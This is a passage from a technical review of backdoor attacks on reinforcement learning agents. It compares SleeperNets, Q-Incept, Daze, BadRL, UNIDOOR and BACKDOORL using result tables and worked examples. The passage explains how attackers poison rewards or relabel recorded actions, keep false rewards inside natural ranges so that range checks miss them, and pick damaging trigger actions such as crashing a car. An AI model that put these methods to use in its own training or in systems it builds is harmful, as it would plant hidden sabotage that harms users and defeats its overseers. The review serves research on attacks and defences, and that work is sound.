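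The tests covered six tasks and used PPO, a popular actor-critic algorithm. In Highway Merge, a car must move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road. In Safety Car, a robotic car drives to a goal among obstacles, and in the Bitcoin task, the agent trades once a day. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three training runs, and normal return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's, capped at 100%. The fixed-reward attack is Kiourti and colleagues' weak version.

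| Task | Target action | Success, SleeperNets | Success, fixed rewards | Normal return, SleeperNets | Normal return, fixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 100% | 57.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 100% | 86.7% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet fully on a fall | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 100% | 73.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
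| Breakout | Move right | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | Move right | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

Attacks with fixed rewards worked almost as well in both Atari games and in Bitcoin trading. *SleeperNets* suggests that the trading agent is easy to attack because it can correct a bad trade the next day, so the target action reduces its total reward only slightly. The two attacks differ most in Highway Merge and Car Racing, where one wrong move can cause a crash or a spin. This fits the calculation with fixed rewards.

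The maximum poisoning rate was low, ranging from 0.005% in Bitcoin trading to 0.5% in the driving tasks. The attacker stopped altering data whenever the success rate reached 100%, which lowered the actual poisoning rate to about 0.001% in Breakout.

The success rate here is measured by recording a normal episode, adding the trigger to every observation, and checking which action the agent would choose. A rate of 100% therefore covers only states that the agent reaches when it is behaving well. After several steps of obeying the trigger, a car may be in a part of the road that it never visits normally, and this test doesn't show what it would do there.

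### Keeping the rewards within natural limits

SleeperNets must give a false reward as large as the future reward it cancels. In the example, the attacker had to give a reward of −9 for the action that led to the better state. If the task's real rewards all lie between −1 and 1, a simple check for rewards outside that range will expose the attack.

Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable the attack without anyone noticing it. If the victim clips the −9 to −1, the values become

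$$Q(\text{target}) = -0.8 + 1.8 = 1$$

$$Q(\text{other}) = -1 + 9 = 8$$

and the agent ignores the target action again. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a realistic problem. In Q*bert, where they give the natural range as 0 to 1, both SleeperNets and the fixed-reward attack produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

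Forcing the agent to take the target action during training, as Kiourti and colleagues' strong attacker does, does not solve the problem. Rathbun and colleagues point out that this makes the agent try the action more often without making it more valuable. For example, an agent repeatedly forced to drive onto the verge will learn accurately that doing so is bad.

Their own attack, Q-Incept, changes the record of what the agent did. The attacker looks for a step where the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded state, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. Suppose that the agent in the example chose the action leading to the state worth 10. The attacker relabels it as the target action and sets the reward to the maximum of 1. The recorded target action now appears to be worth

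$$1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$$

If the attacker gives the minimum reward of −1 when the other action appears with the trigger, that action is worth only 8. The agent learns to prefer the target action, and every reward stays between −1 and 1. In reality, the target action still leads to a state worth 2, but the agent doesn't learn this because the attacker altered the record.

Q-Incept is also an outer-loop attack, so the agent never takes the relabelled action. The car stays in its lane during training and only the record shows it steering onto the verge, so somebody watching would notice nothing unusual.

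The attacker finds good actions by training its own network alongside the agent to estimate action values. It scores each step by how far the action's value is above or below what the agent typically gets, and favours steps with extreme scores. If the score is positive, the attacker relabels the action as the target and gives the highest reward it has seen. If the score is negative and the agent took an action other than the target, the attacker leaves the action unchanged and gives the lowest reward it has seen. It then adjusts the preceding reward, as in SleeperNets, but keeps it between those lowest and highest rewards.

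In the theory's idealised version of this attack, whenever the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the environment responds as if the agent had taken the best action available. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the target action is then optimal in every triggered state and that the best policy for the original task remains optimal in normal states. They still assume that triggered states never occur naturally and that each corresponds to one normal state. They also assume that the attacker can identify the best action exactly, although the practical attack can only approximate it.

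They tested all three attacks on PPO agents, limiting every false reward to the range of real rewards seen so far. These are the average success rates over five training runs:

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | Fixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
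| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

SleeperNets achieved 100% in Highway Merge with unrestricted rewards but only 1.5% here, despite a poisoning rate at least 20 times higher. This result does not contradict the theorem, because its guarantee depends on the size of the rewards. Breakout was again the exception, which Rathbun and colleagues suggest is because single actions matter little there. The player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, whereas in Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the attempt immediately. The original success of fixed rewards in Breakout is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform in less forgiving tasks.

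CAGE-2, a simulated computer network that the agent has to defend, provides the clearest evidence that relabelling is essential. The target action was to do nothing. When the researchers removed only action relabelling from Q-Incept, the success rate fell from 93.2% to below 5%.

Q-Incept usually had little effect on normal performance, but Pacman was an exception. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, agents attacked with Q-Incept averaged a return of 457, compared with 585 for agents attacked with SleeperNets. The difference is larger than the standard deviation of either result. Q-Incept's success rate in that test was also only 60.1%.

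### Changing no rewards at all

SleeperNets and Q-Incept require the attacker to read and alter the victim's training records. The Daze attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* requires neither. The attacker writes the simulator, but the victim's own code computes the rewards. The attacker can't see or change those rewards and doesn't know what task the victim will train the agent for.

Daze uses something that nearly all tasks have in common, which is that acting at random is a bad idea. At each normal step there is a small chance that the simulator will add the trigger to what the agent observes. What happens next depends on the agent's response:

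1. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues normally.
2. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator ignores it and makes a random move instead. It continues to make random moves for several steps, whatever the agent does, and then gives back control.

During the random steps, the agent is in a "dazed" state, which the simulator marks with another change to the observation, such as noise. The mark lets the agent distinguish these steps from normal ones, when its actions still take effect.

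Suppose the car is in a state worth 9, and a burst of random steering would reduce its expected return to 4. If the car obeys the trigger, it loses one timestep and then gets its normal state back, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 after discounting, plus any reward for the idle step. If it disobeys, the random steering leaves it with 4. The car therefore learns to obey from the victim's genuine rewards alone.

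Daze is an inner-loop attack because its attacker acts at each timestep without knowing what will follow. Kiourti and colleagues' attacker had to guess how large a reward would outweigh the consequences of the target action. Daze's attacker doesn't have to guess, because the target action has no consequences during training. A car can learn to accelerate when it sees the trigger without ever having crashed as a result. Once the victim deploys the car, the real engine carries out the action.

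*Beware Untrusted Simulators* proves that any optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is optimal for the original task in every normal state. The main assumption is that a policy that does no better than random in some state is never optimal. This rules out states where all actions are equally good, such as a junction with two equally short routes. The paper argues that this condition is stricter than necessary, because it is enough that random actions can lead the agent to a later state where acting randomly is suboptimal.

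The working attack differs slightly from the one in the proof. In the proof, an agent that obeys the trigger moves forward as if it had seen the normal state and acted on it. The simulator can't determine what the agent would have done, so it returns the same state and waits for the next action. This one-timestep delay slightly lowers the agent's return if later rewards are discounted. In a task where random moves do almost no harm, the delay could lower the return more than the punishment would.

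### Actions that are quantities

Target actions are harder to teach when an action is a set of continuous quantities. In Half-Cheetah, the robot sets a force between −1 and 1 for each of its six joints, and the target action in the Daze tests is −1 for all of them. An action counts as successful if every value is within 0.2 of the target. An agent that chose each value uniformly at random would succeed with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Because it would almost never find the target by accident, it would learn almost nothing from a reward for hitting the target exactly.

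Daze makes the punishment proportional to the error, so the agent benefits from getting closer to the target even before it reaches it. If $d$ is the largest difference between any part of the agent's action and the matching part of the target, the agent loses control for about $k \times d$ random steps. With the usual setting of $k=8$, that is 16 steps when $d=2$ and 4 steps when $d=0.5$.

The next table compares the success rates on three standard simulated robots and two tasks that the researchers designed. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a point. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot must wait for another robot to cross before it goes. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. All the attacks used a poisoning rate of 1%, and each figure is the average of five training runs.

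| Task | Success, Daze | Success, SleeperNets | Success, fixed rewards | Normal return, Daze | Normal return, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 0% | 65.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 99.8% | 65.5% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 393 | 441 |

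Two limitations weaken this comparison. SleeperNets and the fixed-reward attack were designed for a choice among separate actions, so the researchers adapted both by tying the reward to the distance from the target. They acknowledge that better adaptations may be possible. The 1% poisoning rate also excludes Daze's random steps, which made up another 0.2% to 2.3% of training, but the researchers report that the other attacks did no better at higher poisoning rates.

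In Atari games, where the earlier attacks do work, Daze achieved success rates of 97.6% to 99.9% with a poisoning rate of 0.3%. SleeperNets, which had full control of the rewards in this test, achieved 100%. Daze also worked with algorithms that learn action values directly. With TD3, it succeeded in 99.5% to 100% of triggered states on the three standard robots. It succeeded in only 74.1% of triggered states in Breakout with DQN, but tripling the poisoning rate raised this to 90.1%.

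The researchers also put the Intersection and Waiter agents on physical robots, which they believe is the first demonstration of a reinforcement learning backdoor on real hardware. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling in view of the robot's depth camera. Without the trigger, one robot waited its turn at the intersection and the other delivered the ball. When the trigger was present, the first robot drove into the other vehicle, and the second turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. These results show that a backdoor can still work after an agent moves from a simulator to a noisy real camera, but they come from a few recorded runs with no success rate, so they don't show how reliably it works.

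### What the guarantees do not promise

All three theorems show that an agent with an optimal policy for the altered task must also obey the trigger. They do not guarantee that training will reach such a policy, or specify how many triggered states or training steps it would take. A real agent trains for a limited time and learns from samples, and its network has to generalise from the triggered states it has seen to others it hasn't.

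In the theory behind SleeperNets, any positive $c$ is enough for the attack to succeed, because the target action only has to be slightly better than the rest. But in the Highway Merge experiments with $\alpha=1$, the average success rate was 33.5% with $c=5$ and 99.3% with $c=10$. The standard deviation with $c=5$ was 57.7 percentage points, so the attack seems to have worked in some of the three training runs and failed in others.

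Daze shows the same pattern. A very short punishment should still be enough for an optimal agent, but in Hopper the success rate was only 25% to 40% with $k=1$, and it rose to 86% to 94% with $k=8$. More poisoning does not always help. With $k=8$, the success rate fell from 92.4% to 85.8% when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 2%. With $k=16$, the 2% rate also reduced the normal return to 1,408, from about 2,085 for an unpoisoned agent.

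For Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues traced much of the gap to the attacker's network. They suspected that training in Highway Merge, which lasts only 100,000 steps, was too short for the network to learn which actions were good. When they gave the attacker a network that had already finished training on the task, the success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4%, still short of a guarantee. They also note that rewards in this task are never negative, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger.

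Some of the test conditions were also easier than a real attacker could expect. The proofs assume triggers that never occur naturally, and several experiments met this condition by adding an extra on-off value to the agent's input. This isolates the effect of the poisoning method, but a real attacker may have no such input to switch on. The foam sign and the patches on game screens are better tests of a usable trigger. Largely the same group of researchers developed the three attacks and ran all the comparisons above, so independent replications would be valuable.

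An attacker who can guarantee the target action still may not cause harm. The researchers chose most of their target actions because those actions could be damaging at the wrong moment, but they measured the attack success rate and the normal return, not the drop in return.

### Adjusting the attack during training

Other research tries to make attacks succeed within a limited training run, without trying to prove that they always will. In UNIDOOR, by Ma and colleagues, the attacker adjusts the false reward during training. The attacker tracks the attack success rate and a running average of the agent's return, rescaled so that 0 is poor performance and 1 is good. The attacker can raise the false reward if the backdoor is weak and lower it if normal performance suffers. These adjustments are infrequent because training is unstable, and a sudden change can do lasting damage to either the backdoor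 or normal performance.

UNIDOOR also delays the attack until the agent has completed a certain number of episodes or reached a certain level of performance. A backdoor is usually easier to learn than the task itself, so an agent trained on both from the beginning may learn the backdoor and neglect the task.

When actions are continuous, UNIDOOR also replaces some of the recorded actions with the target action. Ma and colleagues consider this essential, because the attacker has nothing to reward if the agent almost never chooses the target action. Daze solves the same problem through its graded punishment, without changing the recorded actions.

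UNIDOOR can also implant several backdoors in one agent, with a different target action for each trigger. One sign could make a car brake and another could make it turn, so an attacker could steer the car along a chosen route by showing them in sequence. With only one trigger, the attacker can force only one action, but forcing it repeatedly can still be very harmful, as Kiourti and colleagues' Seaquest results show.

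Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs and three learning algorithms, and they report that it outperformed earlier attacks. They offer these results as evidence that the method is general, but they do not provide a theorem like those for the other three attacks. However, their attacker adapts to the learning process as it happens, which the theorems do not account for.

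Two further attacks optimise the trigger and the choice of what to alter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*TooBadRL*, 2025) wait until a statistical test finds that the agent's normal performance has stopped improving, then select the part of the observation that most affects the agent's choices and calculate which value to put there. They report success rates of up to 99.9% in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and 98.3% in Hopper. The SpecDRL attack (*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ICML 2026) hides the trigger in the parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive. It alters the most influential timesteps and limits how far the false rewards shift the agent's value estimates. Its reported success rate is close to 100% across 12 Atari games, though the Atari results above suggest that harder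 tasks would be a better test.

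## What counts as the worst action, and can a preset action be the worst?

An attacker who can make an agent take any chosen action still has to work out which action does the most damage. In the country road example this looked easy, because steering into oncoming traffic is clearly the worst move. It is harder in many tasks because the damage depends on what the agent does next, which depends partly on whether the trigger is still present.

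### Four meanings of "worst"

The worst action in a state could be any of these:

1. The action with the lowest immediate reward, $r(s,a)$.
2. The action with the lowest value under the agent's own policy, $Q^\pi(s,a)$.
3. The action with the lowest value under the optimal policy, $Q^*(s,a)$.
4. The action that a return-minimising policy would take, which is the one with the lowest value $Q^-(s,a)$ if every later action is also as harmful as possible.

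Immediate rewards are the easiest to use because an attacker can read them directly from the training data, but they leave out all later consequences.

The other three meanings count later rewards and differ in what they assume about the agent's later actions. Assuming that the agent follows its own policy is right if it takes one bad action and then returns to normal. Assuming that it follows the optimal policy is a convenient substitute, because an attacker can estimate $Q^*$ by training a separate agent in a copy of the environment, without seeing the victim's network. Assuming that it follows the return-minimising policy is right only if the trigger stays on.

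Pattanaik and colleagues, whose 2018 attack perturbs the observations of ordinary agents, defined the worst action as the one with the lowest action value. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* points out that this definition is ambiguous, since an action's value depends on a policy. An attacker usually has access only to the agent's current policy, which is normally far from the worst one, so the action with the lowest value under the current policy can differ from the one with the lowest value under the worst policy.

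### How the length of the trigger changes the answer

A task with two states is enough to show the difference. The agent starts in state A, and there is no discounting.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Episode ends, +5 | Episode ends, −1 | Reward of 0, agent moves to B |
| B | Episode ends, +4 | Episode ends, 0 | Episode ends, −10 |

A well-trained agent takes action 1 in A and collects 5. If it ever reached B, it would take action 1 there too and collect 4.

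Suppose first that the trigger appears only in A. Action 3 takes the agent to B, where it behaves normally again and recovers to +4. Actions 1, 2 and 3 in A are therefore worth 5, −1 and 4, so action 2 is the worst.

Now suppose the trigger stays on. If the agent takes action 3 in A and again in B, it ends with −10. Action 3 in A causes no loss by itself, but it is the only way to reach the large loss.

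| What the trigger makes the agent do | Return, trigger only in A | Return, trigger in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | −1 |
| Take the action with the lowest $Q^*$ | −1 | −1 |
| Follow the return-minimising policy | 4 | −10 |
| Act at random | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Take action 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Take action 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Take action 3 | 4 | −10 |

A random action in B yields (4 + 0 − 10) / 3 = −2 on average. The agent's expected return under random actions is therefore (5 − 1 − 2) / 3 = 2/3 if the trigger lasts, and (5 − 1 + 4) / 3 = 8/3 if the agent recovers in B.

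With a lasting trigger, presetting action 3 pushes the agent's return ten times as far below zero as choosing the action with the lowest $Q^*$, because $Q^*$ is calculated on the assumption that the agent will recover in B, which the attacker prevents. If the trigger disappears after A, however, the agent loses only one point under the return-minimising policy, and action 2 would have done more damage.

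A preset action can therefore be the worst, but only if the most harmful action is the same in every state the agent passes through while the trigger is on. If the 0 and the −10 in state B are swapped, the return-minimising policy still reaches −10 by taking action 3 and then action 2, but the lowest return an attacker can force with a preset action is only −1, by presetting action 2.

In this example, action 2 in A happens to have both the lowest immediate reward and the lowest $Q^*$. If action 2 gave an immediate reward of −1 but led to a reward of 20 later, an attacker who looked only at immediate rewards would still choose it, and the agent would finish with a total reward of 19.

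The worst action can also change when the agent's own policy differs from the optimal one. An agent that always takes action 1 in A never visits B and may not have learned what to do there. If it would act at random in B, action 3 in A is worth −2 under its own policy and is the worst choice, even for a trigger that appears only in A. An attacker who relied on $Q^*$ would expect the agent to recover to +4 after action 3, and would choose action 2 instead.

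All of this fits into one formula. Let $W_k(s)$ be the lowest return that the attacker can force from state $s$ if the trigger lasts for $k$ more actions and the agent then behaves normally. Without discounting, and with $s'$ for the next state,

$$W_0(s) = V^\pi(s), \qquad W_k(s) = \min_a \left[ r(s,a) + W_{k-1}(s') \right]$$

In the example, $W_1(A)$ is the smallest of 5, −1 and 0 + 4, which is −1. For two steps, $W_1(B)$ is −10, so $W_2(A)$ is the smallest of 5, −1 and 0 − 10, which is −10. The formula gives the action with the lowest value under the agent's own policy when $k$ is 1, and the return-minimising policy when $k$ covers the rest of the episode.

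In practice, the attacker may not know $k$. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot be sure how many camera frames will contain it. If the trigger is still visible in B with probability $p$, action 3 in A has an expected return of $-10p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 14p$. This is lower than −1 when $p$ is above 5/14, or about 36%. If the attacker thinks $p$ is lower than that, action 2 is the better choice for the attack.

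### What attacks on ordinary agents show

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that making the worst action as likely as possible does not necessarily minimise the agent's return. The proof concerns adversarial perturbations, whose limited size restricts how much the attacker can change the agent's choices.

The first part of the proof covers an attacker who judges each action by what the agent would collect if it then followed its own policy. The proof uses a small tree of choices, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it then collects 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, an average of 8. If it goes right, it collects 7 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise, an average of 6.8. Going right looks worse for the agent, so the attacker pushes it right.

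But the attacker will also interfere with the second choice. If it can shift each probability by 0.2, the left side drops to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, while the right side drops only to 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4. The attacker should therefore have pushed the agent left, even though that side has the higher value without interference at the second choice. Pushing it right is the same mistake as choosing action 2 under a lasting trigger, and it remains a mistake even if the attacker fully controls the agent's choices.

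The second part of the proof covers an attacker who knows the return-minimising policy and uses its values. The return also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions. If the worst action becomes 20 percentage points more likely, the return falls further when those points come from the best action than when they come from a mediocre one. An attacker who looks only at the worst action's probability has no reason to prefer either. This problem matters much less for a backdoor, because a successful one makes the agent take the intended action almost every time, leaving almost no probability for the others.

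The experiments in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* compare several ways of perturbing agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns action values directly. One method lowers the probability of the agent's best action. Another, from Pattanaik and colleagues, pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest value according to the agent's own network. A third uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker, whose reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. This attacker learns from whole games, so it can accept a harmless step now that leads to a large loss later. These are the average scores over 1,000 episodes, with the same limit on the perturbation for every method within a game:

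| Game | No attack | Avoid the best action | Seek the lowest action value | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 88 | 0 |

The learned attack did the most damage in every game, as expected from the theory. More surprisingly, seeking the lowest action value did less damage than just avoiding the best action in six of the seven games, although the gaps in Freeway and Alien are small.

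This is probably not because the worst action is less harmful than the second-best one. The perturbations were tiny, between 0.0002 and 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and may often have been too small to cause one particular bad action. The value estimates may also be poor for actions that a trained agent rarely takes. The agents also learned from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so their networks did not estimate the actual game score.

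A backdoor attacker isn't bound by the limit on perturbations but still faces the other two problems. Someone who uses a victim's network to identify the worst action relies on the least tested part of that network.

The gap was similar on simulated robots. The victims were PPO agents, and a separately trained network supplied the action values. In Half-Cheetah, the attack that sought the lowest value cut the average return from 7,117 to 489, while two learned attacks cut it to −356 and −660. In Ant, a four-legged walking task, the lowest-value attack brought the average return to 268, and the learned attacks brought it to −872 and −2,580.

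### A preset action used only where it hurts

*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that falls between the two strategies. The trigger is always paired with the same target action, as in the non-optimal action strategy. But the attacker chooses that action for the damage it does, and uses the trigger only in states where the action is especially harmful.

They measure the cost with what they call the attack value. If $a^*$ is the best action in state $s$ and $a^\dagger$ is the target action, it is

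$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, a^*) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger)$$

Suppose the target action is "steer right" and the invented values for the country road are optimal values. The attack value there is 80 − 10 = 70. It would be close to zero on the motorway with the empty exit lane and very high on the mountain road. An attacker who can show the trigger only a few times should save it for the mountain road.

The attack proceeds as follows:

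1. Before the victim starts training, the attacker practises in a simulator of the clean environment and learns to estimate $Q^*$.
2. During the victim's training, the attacker considers only states in which its own policy would take one particular action, such as moving right in Breakout.
3. It calculates the attack value of each such state and goes ahead only if the value is in the top $k$% of those it has seen so far.
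4. It adds the trigger and either forces the target action with a small positive reward or forces another action with an equal negative reward.
5. It stops whenever the altered share of the training steps reaches a fixed limit.

Once the victim has deployed the agent, the attacker again shows the trigger only in states with a high attack value.

In the Breakout example, the target action is to stay still when the paddle should move right. The effect of a brief trigger depends heavily on when it appears, because a single idle step can lose the ball if it is about to arrive, but the paddle can still catch up if the ball is far away.

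It is not entirely clear that the target action is always the same. One sentence in the version that Cui and colleagues presented at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2024 suggests that the attacker picks the best target for each state. But the pseudocode takes a single target action as input, and according to the 2023 version, the action stays fixed throughout an environment.

Cui and colleagues also optimise the trigger pattern so that learning from triggered states changes the network in much the same direction as learning from clean ones. This is meant to make ordinary training reinforce the backdoor instead of gradually erasing it, which lets the attacker alter fewer steps.

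### How much the choice of states contributed

Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues' preset-action attack. Both attacks altered 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Q*bert and Space Invaders. The return drop is the percentage of a normal agent's performance that the backdoored agent lost when the attacker used the trigger. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 30 episodes each.

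| Game | Success, BadRL | Success, TrojDRL | Return drop, BadRL | Return drop, TrojDRL | States with trigger, BadRL | States with trigger, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 87.8% | 4.7% | 12.5% |
| Breakout | 100% | 26.8% | 84.9% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 35.3% | 75.9% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 15.9% | 76.1% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.6% |

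In Breakout, BadRL reduced the agent's score by 85% by showing the trigger in about one in 200 states. Without the trigger, BadRL's agents kept 94% to 100% of normal performance in all four games.

The comparison is much less favourable to TrojDRL than the original tests were. Kiourti and colleagues altered 0.025% of training states, about eight times the poisoning rate used here in Pong and Breakout and about twelve times the rate in the other two games. At 0.025%, the backdoor worked almost every time. They also kept the trigger on until the agent lost a life, whereas Cui and colleagues stopped showing it once TrojDRL had used twice as many triggers as BadRL, unless the game ended first. The results show that BadRL works with far less poisoning, but they do not show that TrojDRL fails when its attacker can alter more states.

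These results also don't show how much of the damage came from choosing the right states. When an agent ignores the trigger in three states out of four, as TrojDRL's did in Breakout, a small drop in return is weak evidence of how harmful the target action would have been. Pong is the fairest comparison because both backdoors worked almost every time. BadRL caused a larger drop in Pong with fewer than two-fifths as many triggers as TrojDRL, which is reasonable evidence that timing helped.

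The tuned trigger seems to matter more for the success rate. Cui and colleagues tested a version of BadRL in Breakout that still chose states by attack value but used a hand-designed trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, it had a success rate of 4.0%, lower than TrojDRL's, and a return drop of 1.2%. At ten times that poisoning rate, the success rate rose to 93.3% and the return drop to 63.5%. They report no variant that keeps the tuned trigger but picks states at random, so the contribution of the attack value remains uncertain.

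Choosing states where a mistake loses the agent more reward might even make the backdoor harder to learn. Like TrojDRL, BadRL uses fixed rewards, which fail if the target action loses the agent too much later reward. That loss is largest in the states BadRL selects. Its false reward, equal to the smallest positive reward in the task, was evidently large enough in these four Atari games, but it may not be in tasks where mistakes lose more reward.

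Cui and colleagues prove that a suitable backdoored policy exists if triggered states never occur naturally and each targeted state has a single best action. Their proof builds an altered environment in which the best action and the target action swap roles whenever the trigger is present. The later theory behind Q-Incept uses a similar idea. BadRL does not make this swap, so the theorem does not guarantee that BadRL's rewards will produce that policy.

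When Cui and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 0.3% of steps in Breakout, the backdoor still worked every time, but the agent kept only 24% of its normal performance. Interfering at critical moments may disrupt learning more than interfering at regular intervals, though they did not test this directly.

### Choosing the moment by looking ahead

The attack value uses $Q^*$, so it measures how much return the agent loses by taking one wrong action and then acting optimally. This suits an attacker who shows the trigger briefly and rarely, but it can miss the harm of an action that leads to a state where the agent, unlike an optimal policy, fails to recover.

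In the two-state example, with action 3 as the target, the attack value is only 5 − 4 = 1 in A, compared with 4 − (−10) = 14 in B. If these states were part of a longer task, the attacker would rank A near the bottom and save the trigger for other states. But the agent never goes to B by itself, so an attacker who skips A loses the chance to cause the loss of 10 in B, which is the only reason to trigger in A.

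An attacker could learn when to trigger the backdoor instead of using a formula. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes this for agents that face an opponent. The opponent trains a separate trigger network, which decides from the opponent's current observation whether to activate the backdoor. The network is trained to maximize the opponent's total reward minus a fixed penalty for each step spent on the trigger. Because this objective covers the whole game, such a network could in principle learn to trigger in a state like A to cause the loss in B. This method doesn't require an estimate of the attack value, but the opponent must profit from the agent's mistakes.

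Some later research on preset actions does not select for damage. Li and colleagues describe BadRL as a step towards optimised triggers because it helps choose which part of the observation to alter. Their own attack optimises the trigger to make the target action as likely as possible, but its objective does not include the harm the action causes.

### Designing the trigger and the policy together

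In BadRL, the attacker chooses a target action, then looks for good moments to use it. Wei and colleagues search for the policy and the trigger together so that they suit each other. The attacker gives the victim the finished policy and interferes with the system while the policy runs.

The test uses a robot in a 6×6 grid. The robot gets a reward of 20 for reaching a high-value target and 2 for a low-value one, and loses 10 if it falls into a trap. It can move in four directions, but it slips to each side with probability 0.1. The attacker can choose when to change that probability to 0 or 0.3, but it sees the robot's position only 80% of the time.

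Unlike most triggers, this one affects the robot's movements and leaves its observations alone. The policy depends only on the robot's position, so the trigger does not change the robot's choices. The danger comes from the routes it takes. A path beside a trap may be acceptable when the robot rarely slips but dangerous when the attacker can make it slip three times as often at the wrong moment. None of the four meanings of "worst action" describes this well, because each move can be sensible under normal conditions.

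During the search, the attacker adjusts both the policy and the trigger towards its own goal as long as the policy earns at least a set share of the best possible return when the trigger is absent. If the policy falls below that share, the attacker adjusts only the policy, to improve its normal performance, until it reaches that share again.

Wei and colleagues first gave the attacker the robot's reward with the sign reversed. When the policy had to earn at least 80% of the best possible return without the trigger, it earned 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. When it had to be fully optimal without the trigger, it earned 7.67 with it. A policy that gives up a little normal performance can therefore be much easier to sabotage. Optimal performance in testing still did not make the robot safe, although some of the loss in that case may reflect how much any good policy would lose on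 a more slippery grid.

They then gave the attacker its own rewards of 20 when the robot reached the low-value target, 10 when it fell into a trap, and −2 when it reached the high-value target. With the trigger active, the attacker's return was 4.73 and the robot's was −1.40. The low-value target is close to some traps, so drawing the robot towards it also made falls more likely.

The robot therefore did worse against an attacker with a different goal (a return of −1.40) than against one trying to minimise its return (1.27). Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that a directly opposed attacker is not necessarily the most dangerous. A simpler explanation is that the return-minimising attacker's search missed a better attack. If both attackers worked under the same limits, the policy and trigger that brought the robot down to −1.40 were available to both. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that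 their algorithm finds only a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve but that may be far from the best. An attacker who aims for the lowest possible return may therefore end up with a policy that is bad but not the worst.

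## How do published attacks make an agent take the worst action?

In most published attacks that force the worst action, the attackers train a second agent to do the task as badly as possible instead of working out that action for each state. They then teach the victim to behave like the second agent whenever it observes the trigger. *BACKDOORL* used this approach in 2021 for two-player games, and Gong and colleagues adapted it to offline datasets a year later.

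### A trigger made of an opponent's moves

The attacker in *BACKDOORL* can only play against the agent and can't alter its observations directly. In the main tests, the attacker triggers the backdoor by standing still for a short time.

The attacker is a developer who trains the policy for the victim or publishes it for download. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains an agent to lose quickly. The opponent's policy stays fixed, and the agent learns to maximise

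$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left( c - r_t \right)$$

where $r_t$ is the normal reward and $c$ is a negative constant. The minus sign makes the agent seek whatever a normal player would avoid. The constant makes every extra step costly, so the agent tries to lose soon.

2. The attacker plays many games with a hard-coded victim. This victim follows a normal winning policy until the opponent shows the trigger, and the losing policy from then on. The opponent shows the trigger in some games and plays normally in the others.

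3. The attacker trains one network to imitate the recorded actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it involves no rewards.

The hard-coded victim already does what the attacker wants, but a user who read its program would find the rule that switches between the two policies. A neural network hides that rule in its parameters. The recordings leave out the variable that records whether the hard-coded victim has seen the trigger, so the network has to learn to recognise the trigger from its observations.

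The trigger is brief, and the victim's LSTM network keeps a fading memory of it for a few hundred steps at most. The victim has to lose before that memory is gone, or it may start playing properly again.

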